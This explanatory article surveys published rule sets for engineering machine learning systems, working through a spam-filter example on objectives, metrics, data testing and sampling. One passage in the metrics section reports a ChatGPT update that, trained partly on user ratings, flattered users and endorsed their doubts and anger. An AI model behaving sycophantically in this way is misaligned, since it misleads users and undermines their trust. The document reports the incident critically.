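# Guidelines and best practices for engineering machine learning systems: what published rule sets cover and what they leave out

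## What the rule sets are and the software process they meet

Guidelines for machine learning engineering are published advice on building and running software that depends partly on a model learned from data. A "rule set" here is any list of such advice, whether its items are called rules, tests, practices, principles or requirements. Martin Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning* is probably the best known, with 43 rules based on the experience of Google's teams and meant for anyone with a basic knowledge of the field. Other companies, universities, publicly funded institutes and standards bodies have published their own lists.

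Most readers of these rule sets already have a process for making software. A machine learning system is a product whose behaviour depends partly on a learned model, together with the software around that model. Building one causes problems in particular parts of the existing process, and many of the rules address those problems.

### How a machine learning system works

A hypothetical messaging service carries 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 50,000 (5%) are spam, and its operator wants to stop the spam before anyone reads it. An engineer could write conditions by hand, such as blocking any message with more than three links or any sender who has written to 500 strangers in an hour. A learned filter replaces those conditions with a model.

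The team begins by collecting examples. Each example is a past message with a label, the right answer, which here is either "spam" or "legitimate". The team also chooses features, the properties of a message that the model will use, such as the number of links or the age of the sender's account. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the message is spam. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve a chosen number called the objective, such as the average error of the predicted probabilities on the labelled messages.

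Serving means running the trained model on live requests. When a new message arrives, the service computes its features, the model returns a probability, and the service blocks the message if the probability is above a chosen threshold. The pipeline is the software that gathers the data, trains the model and delivers it to the product.

Suppose this filter blocks 75% of the spam and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate messages. (The 75% comes from an example of Zinkevich's; the other figures are made up.) Each day it then stops 37,500 spam messages and lets 12,500 through. It also blocks 19,000 of the service's 950,000 legitimate messages, so about a third of the 56,500 messages it blocks are legitimate.

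### What a conventional software process expects

In a conventional process, a team writes down requirements, designs a program to meet them, writes the code, has colleagues review it, tests the result against the specification, releases it and then maintains it. Modern teams repeat these steps quickly. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of Microsoft's own teams, describes more than a decade of Agile development there, meaning short cycles with constant feedback, followed by a move to DevOps. A book extract on InformIT defines DevOps as a set of practices for shortening the time between a change to the code and its normal use in production without loss of quality. Teams rely heavily on automated tests to achieve this.

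Automated tests need right answers to compare with. A payroll program's specification fixes the tax on a given salary, so a different result is a bug. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for the spam filter. Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that teams need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. The filter's team can instead require it to block at least 75% of spam and at most 2% of legitimate messages overall. A tester who finds one blocked birthday invitation has not shown that the filter violates this requirement, because it allows 19,000 legitimate messages to be blocked each day.

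Software testers call a source of right answers a test oracle. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) cites two surveys of engineers, both of which concluded that machine learning components are hard to test because they lack an oracle, they often behave nondeterministically, and it is hard to measure how much of their behaviour a set of tests covers. The spam filter has a partial oracle, since people can label a sample of messages for the team to test against, but this only gives an estimate of the filter's quality on messages like those in the sample.

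Changes cause as much trouble as tests. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, compares training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. In training, the source is both the code and the data, so a change in the data changes the program and can get past every control a team has placed on its code. For example, if another team at the messaging company starts recording account age in hours instead of days, the age the filter receives for every account will be 24 times too large. Nobody will have edited the filter's code, so reviewers will see no change and the old tests will still pass.

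In their interviews and survey, Amershi and colleagues found three differences between machine learning and conventional software development. Finding, managing and versioning data is harder than doing the same for code. Adapting or reusing a model takes skills that software teams often lack. Models are also hard to keep separate as modules, because they can affect one another during training and tuning even when their builders meant to isolate them. The conventional process still applies. Breck and colleagues left ordinary good practice, such as thorough unit tests and a well-defined release process, out of their list because they assumed teams would need it anyway.

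### Technical debt in machine learning

Engineers at Google called the cost of this misfit technical debt, and the name stuck. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992 to describe the future maintenance cost of shortcuts taken now. *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, argued that machine learning makes it remarkably easy to run up such costs. The longer 2015 paper explains that teams can build a machine learning system quickly and cheaply and then find it expensive to maintain, and that the debt is hard to spot because it lies in the connections between components, where a reviewer reading one file will not see it.

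The best-known part is a principle Sculley and colleagues call Changing Anything Changes Everything. Training sets the weights of a model's features together, so no input is really independent. If the filter's team adds the number of recipients as a feature, training may shift weight away from the number of links, because spam tends to have many recipients and many links. A message with many links and a single recipient would then get a lower spam score than before, though nobody intended to treat such messages differently.

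Thresholds go stale in a similar way, and Sculley and colleagues mention marking spam as one example. After retraining on new data, a model's scores may be slightly higher while the hand-set threshold stays the same. If this raises the share of messages wrongly blocked from 2% to 3%, the filter blocks another 9,500 legitimate messages every day.

Data dependencies are another concern. A compiler can list dependencies between pieces of code, but in 2015 few tools did this for data, so a team could build on someone else's signal and lose track of the dependency. Even correcting that signal can do harm. If it was consistently wrong, the model has been fitted to the error, and an unannounced fix makes its predictions less accurate. Undisclosed use of a model's output creates a similar problem. If another team used the filter's spam scores to order people's contact lists, every improvement to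 the filter would reorder those lists. Sculley and colleagues also estimate that a mature system may consist of at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", the supporting code that moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

These are observations by experienced people, without measurements. The only loss for which the paper gives a figure is the $465 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code, which is a hazard in any software. Sculley and colleagues concede that the metaphor gives teams no strict metric to track.

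Later researchers found a partial measure of technical debt in the comments where programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, recount an earlier comparison of 318 machine learning projects with 318 others, which found such admissions twice as dense in the machine learning code. This fits the argument of 2015. In their own study of 477 code repositories, a detector flagged 4.10% of comments as admitting debt in machine learning projects and 3.95% in projects built on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. The second figure is too high, because 166 of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers read from the language-model projects were false alarms, which suggests a true share nearer 2%. The comparison between the two groups holds only if the detector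 errs about equally often on both.

A count of the debt developers admit to also misses any debt they haven't noticed. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that without a specification for a prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model, failure is undefined and the developer has nothing to admit. Even so, *PromptDebt* (2025) found that prompts were the most common source of admitted debt specific to language-model projects. The missing specification is still the underlying problem, eleven years after the paper that made it famous.

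### The five families of rule set

The papers on technical debt identified problems but, as Breck and colleagues remark, mostly did not explain how to address them. The rule sets are attempts to supply the remedies. They fall into five families and differ considerably in their intended readers and in the basis for their claims.

| Family | Author and year | Items | System in mind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
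| Engineering rules | Zinkevich, 2017 or earlier | 43 rules | Ranking, advertising and spam filtering at Google | Experience of the author and Google teams |
| Engineering rules | Breck and colleagues, 2017 | 28 tests | Models that retrain continuously and answer live requests | Experience at Google; interviews with 36 teams |
| Practice catalogues | Serban and colleagues (the SE4ML project), 2020 | 29 practices, later 45 | Any software with a machine learning component | Literature review; survey of 313 practitioners |
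| Practice catalogues | Amershi and colleagues, 2019 | Nine workflow stages, with practices in prose | Microsoft products | 14 interviews; 551 survey replies |
| Practice catalogues | Horneman and colleagues, 2019 | 11 practices | AI systems for US defence | The authors' own work |
| Company responsible-AI guidelines | Individual companies, various years | Varies | AI products that affect people | Company values and policy; product experience |
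| Standards | Standards bodies, various years | Varies | Organisations that build, buy or run AI | Agreement among committee members |
| Guides for language-model products | Model vendors and practitioners, recent years | Varies | Chatbots, assistants and agents | Experience with early products |

The two engineering sets complement each other. Zinkevich focuses on how to build a system, while Breck and colleagues focus on its reliability once built and provide a score for it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework for companies choosing an AI platform, places its own scoring instrument in the tradition of Breck and colleagues' paper.

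For the SE4ML (software engineering for machine learning) project, Serban and colleagues ran 64 search queries and selected 21 relevant documents. From these and the academic papers they already knew, they drew 23 practices. They then added six from ordinary software engineering, such as automated regression tests and a shared backlog of work, because people who come from machine learning may never have encountered them. They classify 15 of the 29 practices as new, eight as adaptations and six as traditional, so almost half of the catalogue is conventional software engineering in some form.

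The catalogue has since grown from 29 practices to 45, according to Serban's *End to end machine learning engineering*. The online list, SE-ML's *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning*, has 46 entries because two are numbered 24. Much of the growth is in governance. The first version had one governance practice, on fairness and privacy, while the current version has seven, including risk assessments, outside audits and safe channels for raising concerns.

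*AI Engineering*, by Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, instead offers 11 practices for decision makers, primarily those in the US Department of Defense. All three work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Because of its audience, the advice is broad, such as making sure that the problem needs AI, putting subject experts on the team, and budgeting for change over the system's whole life.

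Responsible-AI guidelines cover fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. They concern whether a product should behave as it does, even when it runs perfectly. Standards apply to whole organisations and their procedures. Other guides cover language-model products, including agents (language models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps). Teams building these products usually rent a model that another company has trained, so much of the older advice about features and labels does not obviously apply.

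### Where Zinkevich's rules come from, and how far experience carries

Zinkevich ordered his rules by the stage of a project. Rules 1 to 3 come before any machine learning and help a team judge whether it is time to use it. Rules 4 to 15 cover the first pipeline, which should be reliable before it becomes sophisticated. Rules 16 to 37, the longest part, cover adding features, studying the model's errors, and training-serving skew, which is a difference between a model's performance in training and in live use. Rules 38 to 43 apply once improvements become scarce. Zinkevich warns that his advice for this stage is more speculative and that teams have to work out their own approach.

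The rules are hard to date exactly. Breck and colleagues cited them in 2017 as an invited talk at a workshop of NIPS, a machine learning conference, but the online version mentions an event of July 2020, so somebody has edited it since. The examples come from the Google Play app store, YouTube's recommendations, Google Plus (a social network that Google closed to personal accounts in 2019), advertising and spam filtering. Many of these products had enormous numbers of users, whose clicks and installs served as free labels, often within seconds, and a bad ranking usually did little harm. A hospital that wants to predict a rare complication has few examples and waits months for its labels, and its errors can do serious harm, so it should reconsider the advice to launch early and keep iterating.

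The same caution applies to the ML Test Score. Some of the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed worked only with images or audio and felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues partly disagreed, saying that inspecting raw data by hand still matters for images and audio.

Much of this literature consists of practitioners' reports of their own experience. According to *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020), engineers at large companies discuss their problems and home-made solutions in blog posts, talks and position papers, but academic research is limited. Mojica-Hanke (2023), in *Towards machine learning guided by best practices*, describes Zinkevich's rules as general practices "derived from anecdotal evidence". Serban and colleagues defend using such material because academic coverage is incomplete and practitioners know their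 circumstances, but they also say that it lacks strong empirical support.

Expert review does not always remove contradictory advice. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (2023) lists 127 practices taken from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and validated by four machine learning experts. Mojica-Hanke, reporting on an earlier state of that work, notes that the experts approved some practices that recommend opposite actions. Opposite practices may each be right in different situations, but a team cannot tell from a bare list which one applies.

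The lists are also not independent. Sculley is an author of both the debt papers and the ML Test Score. The ML Test Score acknowledges Zinkevich's comments on its drafts, and the SE4ML catalogue includes practices from it and from the 2015 debt paper. A recommendation that appears in all of them may therefore rest on the experience of one group of colleagues at one company.

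## Deciding whether to use machine learning and what to optimise

Suppose the messaging company has a spam problem and no filter yet. Before anyone collects labels, the team has to decide whether a model is worth building and which number it should be trained to improve. Zinkevich covers the first decision in a few short rules and returns to the second at every stage of a project.

### Starting without a model

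Zinkevich's Rule 1 is not to be afraid of launching a product without machine learning. A model needs examples from the product it will serve, and a new product has none. A team can borrow data from a different problem, but Zinkevich expects the resulting model to do worse than a heuristic, meaning a simple hand-written rule. For example, an app store can rank apps by number of installs, and an anti-spam team can block anyone who has sent spam before.

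Zinkevich adds that if machine learning would give a 100% boost, a heuristic "will get you 50% of the way there". By that estimate, hand-written rules would stop about 18,750 of the 37,500 spam messages that the learned filter blocks each day. The estimate is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, and the true share must vary a lot. A list of known spammers would miss almost all spam from people who open a new account for every campaign, but it might do nearly as well as a model if the same few accounts sent most of the spam. A team can find out which case it is in by running its hand-written rules for a month.

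Google's *Understand the problem*, part of a newer course on framing machine learning problems, gives a procedure for deciding whether to use a model. The team states its goal without mentioning machine learning, improves its existing solution as far as it can, and uses the result as a benchmark. It then asks how much better a model could be, what the model would cost, and who would maintain it for years. A small improvement can still pay for itself in a large system. The product must also be able to act on the prediction, which otherwise has no value.

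Rule 2 is to design metrics before deciding what the model will do. Users are more willing to permit data collection early on, and a team can't go back later to collect data it didn't record. Early metrics also show what changes when the product does. A team may plan to optimise daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day, and then notice that even dramatic redesigns barely affect it. The messaging company should therefore start counting spam reports months before it has a filter.

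Rule 3 sets a limit on Rule 1. A simple heuristic is enough to launch a product, but Zinkevich considers a complex one unmaintainable. If the anti-spam team began with two conditions and now has 140, with exceptions for newsletters and school announcements, a model will probably be easier to update. This seems to conflict with the papers on technical debt, which describe the model as the part that is hard to maintain. Both views can be right, since a model may be hard to maintain and 140 tangled conditions even harder, but Zinkevich doesn't measure how complex a heuristic has to be before a model is easier to maintain.

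Rule 4 is to keep the first model simple, because it brings the biggest gain and most of the early trouble comes from the infrastructure. The team has to work out how examples will reach the training program, what counts as a good or bad result, and whether the product will run the model live or look up scores computed in advance. Some teams aim for a "neutral" first launch, deliberately putting off gains from machine learning to concentrate on the pipeline.

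Lack of data is a weaker reason to wait than it was when Zinkevich wrote. Google's *Framing an ML problem*, from the same course, notes that large language models often classify text better than models trained for the specific task. The messaging company could rent one and sort messages on its first day without any labelled messages. But it would pay for a million classifications a day, and it would still need labelled messages to measure how often the model was wrong.

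Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, last updated in 2021) is a guide to designing AI products that starts from what users need. It lists situations in which AI is probably better than fixed rules, such as detecting rare events that keep changing, like credit card fraud. It also lists situations in which AI is probably worse, such as when the harm from errors outweighs the benefit of a small rise in the success rate. Spam filtering arguably belongs on both lists. In the accompanying worksheet, *User Needs + Defining Success*, the team writes down the case for and against AI before going further.

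### Choosing an objective

Under Rule 12, teams should not overthink which objective to optimise, because early in a project most metrics rise together, including those nobody is optimising. Under Rule 13, they should choose an objective that is simple, observable and attributable. In practice, this means a user action that the team can trace to one thing the system did, such as clicking a particular link or marking a particular message as spam.

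Zinkevich advises against modelling indirect effects at first, such as whether the user came back the next day. These are better suited to experiments and launch decisions. A user who quits on Thursday may have left because of Tuesday's spam or because a friend left, so the team has no particular message to label. Zinkevich advises against ever using a model to work out happiness, satisfaction or the company's health, and recommends measurable proxies instead.

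Spam reports pass all three of Rule 13's tests but would still mislead the filter's team. People can only report messages they receive, so a filter that blocked all 1,000,000 messages would produce no spam reports. The team therefore needs another way to measure the 19,000 wrongly blocked messages.

Zinkevich suggests adding a policy layer on top of the simple objective. This layer is a small amount of hand-written logic that uses the model's output to make the final decision. The messaging service could use one to deliver every message from a saved contact, whatever its score. Under Rule 15, the layer also keeps spam filtering separate from quality ranking, which orders posts by how good they are. Spammers copy the signals a ranking model rewards, so spam features change constantly and a learned spam model needs updating at least daily. The team should design the ranking model for posts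 made in good faith and combine the two systems afterwards.

Rule 25 is to judge a model by what the product does with its predictions. Suppose the filter's objective is log loss, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, and the service blocks messages that score above 0.80. Retraining raises the score of 10,000 obvious spam messages from 0.95 to 0.99, and that of 300 invitations from 0.78 to 0.82. Total log loss falls because the small improvements on the spam outweigh the added error on the invitations. But the service was already blocking the spam, so the only change for users is that it now blocks 300 invitations too. Zinkevich would look for a different feature, and would revisit the objective if this kept happening.

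Google's course gives a similar example about storing videos. A company keeps a video in a fast cache if it expects at least 30 views. For a video that gets exactly 30, predictions of 28 and 32 are equally wrong, so training penalises them equally, but only the prediction of 32 puts the video in the cache. The course recommends predicting the decision itself if the threshold is fixed, and predicting the number of views if the threshold is likely to change.

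Objectives also go out of date. Rule 27 is to measure the problems people complain about. For example, if staff think Google Play's search shows too many gag apps, human raters can identify them, and the team can use the count as a metric, a feature or part of the objective. Rule 38 applies when progress stalls because the objective no longer matches what the company wants. Adding features won't help then, so the team has to change the objective or the product's goals.

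### When metrics disagree

Zinkevich's Rule 39 describes launch decisions as a proxy for long-term goals. In his example, an engineer adds a feature that improves the objective, and a live experiment shows more app installs. At the launch meeting, someone points out that daily active users fell by 5%, and the team decides not to launch.

| System | Daily active users | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
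| A | 1 million | $4 million |
| B | 2 million | $2 million |

System A has one million daily users and earns $4 million a day, while system B has two million daily users and earns $2 million a day. According to Zinkevich, a team running either system would be unlikely to switch to the other. This looks irrational. If a team values each daily user at v dollars a day on top of revenue, A is worth 4 + v million dollars a day and B is worth 2 + 2v million. The two are equal only when v is 2, so a team running A should switch if v is higher, and a team running B should switch if v is lower.

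Zinkevich attributes this to risk. Predicted changes in metrics may not happen, and each metric covers a danger that worries the team. Switching from A to B would halve revenue to gain users who might leave, and the reverse switch would lose half the users for revenue that might not last. Teams act as if every metric had a floor, and if the floors are today's values, neither switch is allowed. Zinkevich mentions a training method that works this way, setting a lower bound for each metric and optimising a weighted sum within those bounds.

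This describes how cautious teams behave, but it doesn't quite show that they are right. If the experiment's figures were reliable, a team that refused both switches would just be favouring whatever it already had. Zinkevich gives no method for setting the floors, and says that launches are easy only when no metric gets worse.

### Does a happy user stay longer?

Rule 13 includes time on site as one proxy for happiness, since "if the user is happy, they will stay on the site longer". A team that optimises this proxy relies on the converse, that people who stay longer are happier. But people may also stay because they are angry or can't find what they came for.

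*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this on Twitter. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

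The engagement-ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher on what users said they wanted (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings), and among political tweets they scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking makes people spend more time on the site. The study covers about two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

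*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap for news. Young adults curated feeds according to their own preferences, and these feeds had less in common with the feed that maximised engagement than randomly ordered feeds did.

A larger experiment changed the rankings themselves. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people to either the normal rankings or one of five alternatives designed mainly to reduce political hostility. A browser extension altered their desktop feeds for six months. Averaged over the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The researchers were not trying to make users happier, so this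 is only an indirect test of Rule 13. Still, a team that measured only active time would have judged the change a failure on Facebook and Reddit but a success on X.

The evidence better supports Zinkevich's other proxy, that satisfied users come back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using a platform, and that adding measures of quality can keep more of them. That benefit can take months to appear. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users, their activity rose at first,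 with views of posts up about 0.4% after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms usually run launch experiments for one or two weeks, which in both cases would have favoured the ranking that did worse in the long run.

Teams can also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items, and several had trained models to predict the answers. Rule 13's advice to keep satisfaction away from the model is therefore out of date for companies of that size, although one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The way a team asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When they set their preferences through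 a structured manual process instead, they favoured neither feed clearly (33% to 28%).

Optimising for what users say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the tweets users said they wanted, it contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side.

Zinkevich's rules already address much of this. Rule 12 warns against confusing the objective with the health of the product, Rule 13 requires human judgement to connect the two, and Rule 39 treats even the launch metrics as proxies. Under these rules, proxies are provisional and people are supposed to overrule them. Old proxies are hard to give up, however. Google's course warns that training on watch time favours long videos and training on clicks favours clickbait, but it still defines success for its example video app as users spending 20% more time on the site.

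People can also fail to overrule a proxy when they should. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Training had used a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to cause the problem. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway, began withdrawing the update within days, and called the launch "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. Rule 39 would have been a reason to heed the testers, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh a vague unease against good metrics.

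### Finding out what the system should do

Zinkevich mostly assumes that the team already knows which problem it is solving. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2022. Respondents rated understanding the problem as both the most relevant and the most complex of a project's seven stages.

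Only 11% of respondents said that requirements engineers handled requirements, while about 56% named project leaders and 55% named data scientists. About 17% said that nobody documented the requirements. Two-thirds counted managing customers' expectations among the most difficult tasks. Only 45% of respondents' projects reached production, and respondents most often named trouble understanding the problem as the main cause of failure.

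The researchers recruited respondents through partner companies and social media, so most answers came from Europe and South America. They asked respondents what they thought caused projects to fail, but did not examine the failed projects. The survey is good evidence of where practitioners feel unsure what to do, but weaker evidence that better requirements would have saved those projects.

Rule 23 is the closest Zinkevich comes to a method for this stage. It recommends inventing typical users early and watching real people try the product later. Google PAIR's guidebook goes further by having teams interview people and map how they do the task now, before deciding whether to automate it or help people do it themselves. If a team automates the task, people should almost always be able to check and undo what the system does.

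The guidebook also covers errors that a team cannot accept. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a miss. A fire alarm that stays silent in a fire is far worse than one that goes off for no reason, yet teams are tempted to weigh the two kinds of error equally. For the message filter, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is about two-thirds, and recall (the share of real cases caught) is 75%. On the worksheet, the team chooses whether to favour precision or recall and writes down what users will lose as a result.

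People who are affected by the product but don't use it get less attention. A clinic may send appointment reminders into the messaging service from outside, and if the filter blocks them, neither the clinic nor the patient will know. Google PAIR advises teams to look for such people in feedback after launch and talk to them, but by then a patient may already have missed an appointment. Company impact assessments consider effects on these people earlier.

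Zinkevich also has no rule for abandoning a project, even though most of the projects in the survey never reached production. Google's course does have a category for models that are "not good enough, and never will be", but it gives no test for recognising a hopeless case in time. According to the course, a model can also score well on its own metrics when even a perfect version would miss the product's goal. The guidebook's template for success metrics could supply the missing test, because the team fills in a metric, a threshold and the action it will take if the metric crosses that threshold, and that action could be to stop the project.

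### A requirement for the message filter

With these additions, the messaging company could write a requirement like the following. The numbers are invented.

1. The filter blocks at least 75% of spam and at most 2% of legitimate messages, and stops at least 10,000 more spam messages a day than the hand-written rules.
2. It never blocks messages from saved contacts or from registered clinics, schools and emergency services, whatever their score.
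3. Recipients can find and restore any blocked message for 30 days.
4. Senders can ask for a review and get an answer within two days, even if they have no account.
5. If the filter misses the first target in two monthly checks in a row during its first six months, the company goes back to the hand-written rules and ends the project.

Zinkevich's rules would have led the team to the first item, and they supply the policy layer that carries out the second. The team would have had to think of the clinic, the right to a review and the date for giving up without them. Some of these items also conflict with blocking spam, since spammers can use the review process to learn what gets through. The team will have to settle that conflict with the people who run the filter.

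The 2% limit needs the same scrutiny, preferably from users, because the percentage can make the loss sound small. At that rate, someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose one every two or three days.

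## Preparing data and features

To meet its requirement, the filter's team needs labelled messages for training and features that the pipeline can compute reliably every day. The rule sets are detailed and practical on this work. Under them, a team treats data roughly as a conventional process treats code, testing it, giving it an owner and removing what is no longer used. The rule sets contain much less advice about where data comes from and who produces it.

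### Testing the data and the code behind it

The ML Test Score has seven data tests. For the first, a team writes its expectations about each feature into a schema, a file that a program can use to check the data. Breck and colleagues give the example of an adult's height, which is surely between one and ten feet. The filter's schema might require a whole number of links, a known account age for at least 99% of messages and, if the service is ten years old, an account age between 0 and 3,650 days. A team can start from statistics of its training data and correct them using its knowledge of the subject. It can also write down its expectations before looking at the data, so the existing values don't influence them.

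This schema would partly catch the earlier fault, where another team starts recording account age in hours instead of days. The range check flags accounts older than about 152 days (roughly 3,650 hours). Newer accounts pass with ages that are just as wrong, so the team should also check the average. Under Rule 5, Zinkevich would also have the team check that features are filled in, read some of the raw training data where privacy permits, and compare its statistics with those of the same data processed elsewhere.

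The code that computes features needs unit tests. One Google team that Breck and colleagues interviewed discovered that the thousand-line file that created its input features had no tests. Bugs in feature code are hard to find later because the same code often prepares both the training data and the test data. If the spam filter's link counter misses shortened links, it misses them in both, and the filter catches less spam than it could. A unit test using a message with one shortened link would expose the bug immediately.

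Checking the data that remains won't show a team what its pipeline has dropped. Zinkevich's Rule 6, which warns about copying pipelines, comes from a failure of this kind at Google Plus. The pipeline for a page called What's Hot dropped older posts because that page ranked fresh ones. A team copied the pipeline for the Stream, where older posts still mattered, and it continued to drop them. Google Play had the opposite problem when a new pipeline for its apps page also took in examples from the games page, with no feature to tell them apart. Zinkevich offers no test for copied pipelines. A simple one would be to count the examples before and after each step and have someone explain every drop.

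### Choosing features and removing them

The filter's team already has hand-written rules, and Rule 7 lists four ways to reuse them. The team can keep a rule outside the model, for instance by blocking known spammers. It can give the model a rule's output as a feature, or give it the rule's raw inputs, such as the number of strangers a sender has written to. It can also change the label. In Zinkevich's example, a store that wants users to download good apps multiplies the download label by the app's average star rating.

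Rule 26 is to find more features by studying errors. A new feature helps only with cases that the objective counts as errors. If Google Play's search maximises installs and people install gag apps, a "gag app" feature won't push them down the list. But if a filter wrongly blocks many long messages, Zinkevich would add about a dozen features for different lengths and use training to determine which matter.

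Rule 11 is to know who maintains each feature, and to record what it is, where it came from and how it should help. SE-ML recommends the same and rates it as medium difficulty. Ownership matters because a team that gets its features from a much larger service may need something from the data that the service's engineers never check. In interviews for the ML Test Score, several such teams said those engineers would notice any problem.

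Every feature also adds computing time, memory use and dependence on other teams' data. To find out whether a feature is worth keeping, a team can retrain the model without it and measure how much accuracy drops. This test can be misleading when features overlap, as the numbers of links and recipients do. Either may look useless while the other is present, so removing both might reduce accuracy a lot. The team should remove one, retrain, and then test the other again.

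Rule 22 is to delete features that nobody uses, since someone can always add them back. Zinkevich also considers coverage, the share of examples a feature applies to. Personalisation features that cover only 8% of users won't achieve much. But a feature that covers 1% of examples is well worth having if 90% of those examples are positive. In the messaging service, such a feature would apply to 10,000 messages a day, and 9,000 of them would be spam, which is 18% of all the spam.

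This advice can be reconciled with Rule 19, which favours millions of very specific features, because most of the maintenance goes into feature columns, Google's term for sets of related features. A column for the web addresses that messages link to might contain a million features but have one source, one piece of code and one owner.

Two more of the data tests cover banned features and the speed of adding new ones. If the company forbids some features, such as a user's age, a program should enforce the ban on every live model, because people try many features while experimenting. The team should also be able to add features quickly. Breck and colleagues say that a highly efficient team can get from an idea to a live feature in one to two months, even in a global system. Combining existing data in new ways is easier than adding a new source, which requires the team to negotiate with the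 source's owner and then either reconstruct past values or wait for new ones to accumulate. Under Zinkevich's Rule 16, a feature delayed past this version can go into the next one.

### Sampling without distorting the totals

A large service may have more data than it can train on. In Rule 30, Zinkevich advises against using files 1 to 12 and ignoring files 13 to 99. If the files were in date order, for example, a spam filter's training data would contain no recent spam. He recommends importance weighting instead. The team keeps each example with a known probability and gives those it keeps a larger weight in training.

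If the probability is 30%, the weight is 1 divided by 0.3, or 10/3. An example that would count as 1 in the full data now has a 30% chance of counting as 10/3 and a 70% chance of counting as 0. On average, it counts as

0.3 × 10/3 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.

The same is true of every example, so any total over the examples is also right on average, including the total error that training is meant to reduce.

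Suppose the filter's team keeps all 50,000 spam messages from one day and 30% of the 950,000 legitimate ones, or about 285,000. Without weights, spam would make up 15% of the training data instead of 5%. The model's spam probabilities would be too high, and the filter would block too many legitimate messages at its usual threshold. If the team gives each spam message a weight of 1 and each legitimate message a weight of 10/3, the legitimate messages count as 950,000 again and the spam share returns to 5%.

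The weighted totals are right only on average, and the random error is proportionally largest for small groups. The weighted count of legitimate messages would typically be off by about 1,500 out of 950,000, which hardly matters. For a clinic that sends 20 messages a day, the count would typically be off by about 7. A team can avoid this error by keeping every example from small groups, with a weight of 1.

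Zinkevich allows one exception, letting teams drop data that users never saw. This exception suits a ranking system better than a filter, because users never see the messages a filter blocks.

### Leaving some messages unfiltered

If the team trains on users' spam reports, its examples come only from messages that the current filter let through. A filter that blocks nearly every fake lottery message will leave almost none in the new training data, and the next model may treat them as harmless. Under Rule 34, the service therefore delivers a random 1% of its traffic unfiltered and uses those messages as training data.

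They number 10,000 a day and contain about 500 spam messages, of which the filter would have blocked 375.

| Per day | Everything filtered | 1% held out |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 37,500 | 37,125 |
| Share of spam blocked | 75% | 74.25% |
| Spam delivered | 12,500 | 12,875 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 19,000 | 18,810 |
| Examples the filter did not select | 0 | 10,000 |

Users receive 3% more spam, and 190 legitimate messages arrive that the filter would have blocked. Zinkevich considers the method less viable once a filter blocks 95% or more of spam. At 95%, 2,500 spam messages a day would normally get through, and the held-out traffic would add 475, an increase of 19%.

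A team that only wants to measure its filter can hold out less. Zinkevich suggests 0.1% or even 0.001%, and says 10,000 examples are enough for a quite accurate estimate. Collecting that many would take the messaging service ten days at 0.1% and 1,000 days at 0.001%. Only about 500 of the 10,000 examples would be spam, so the estimate of the 75% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

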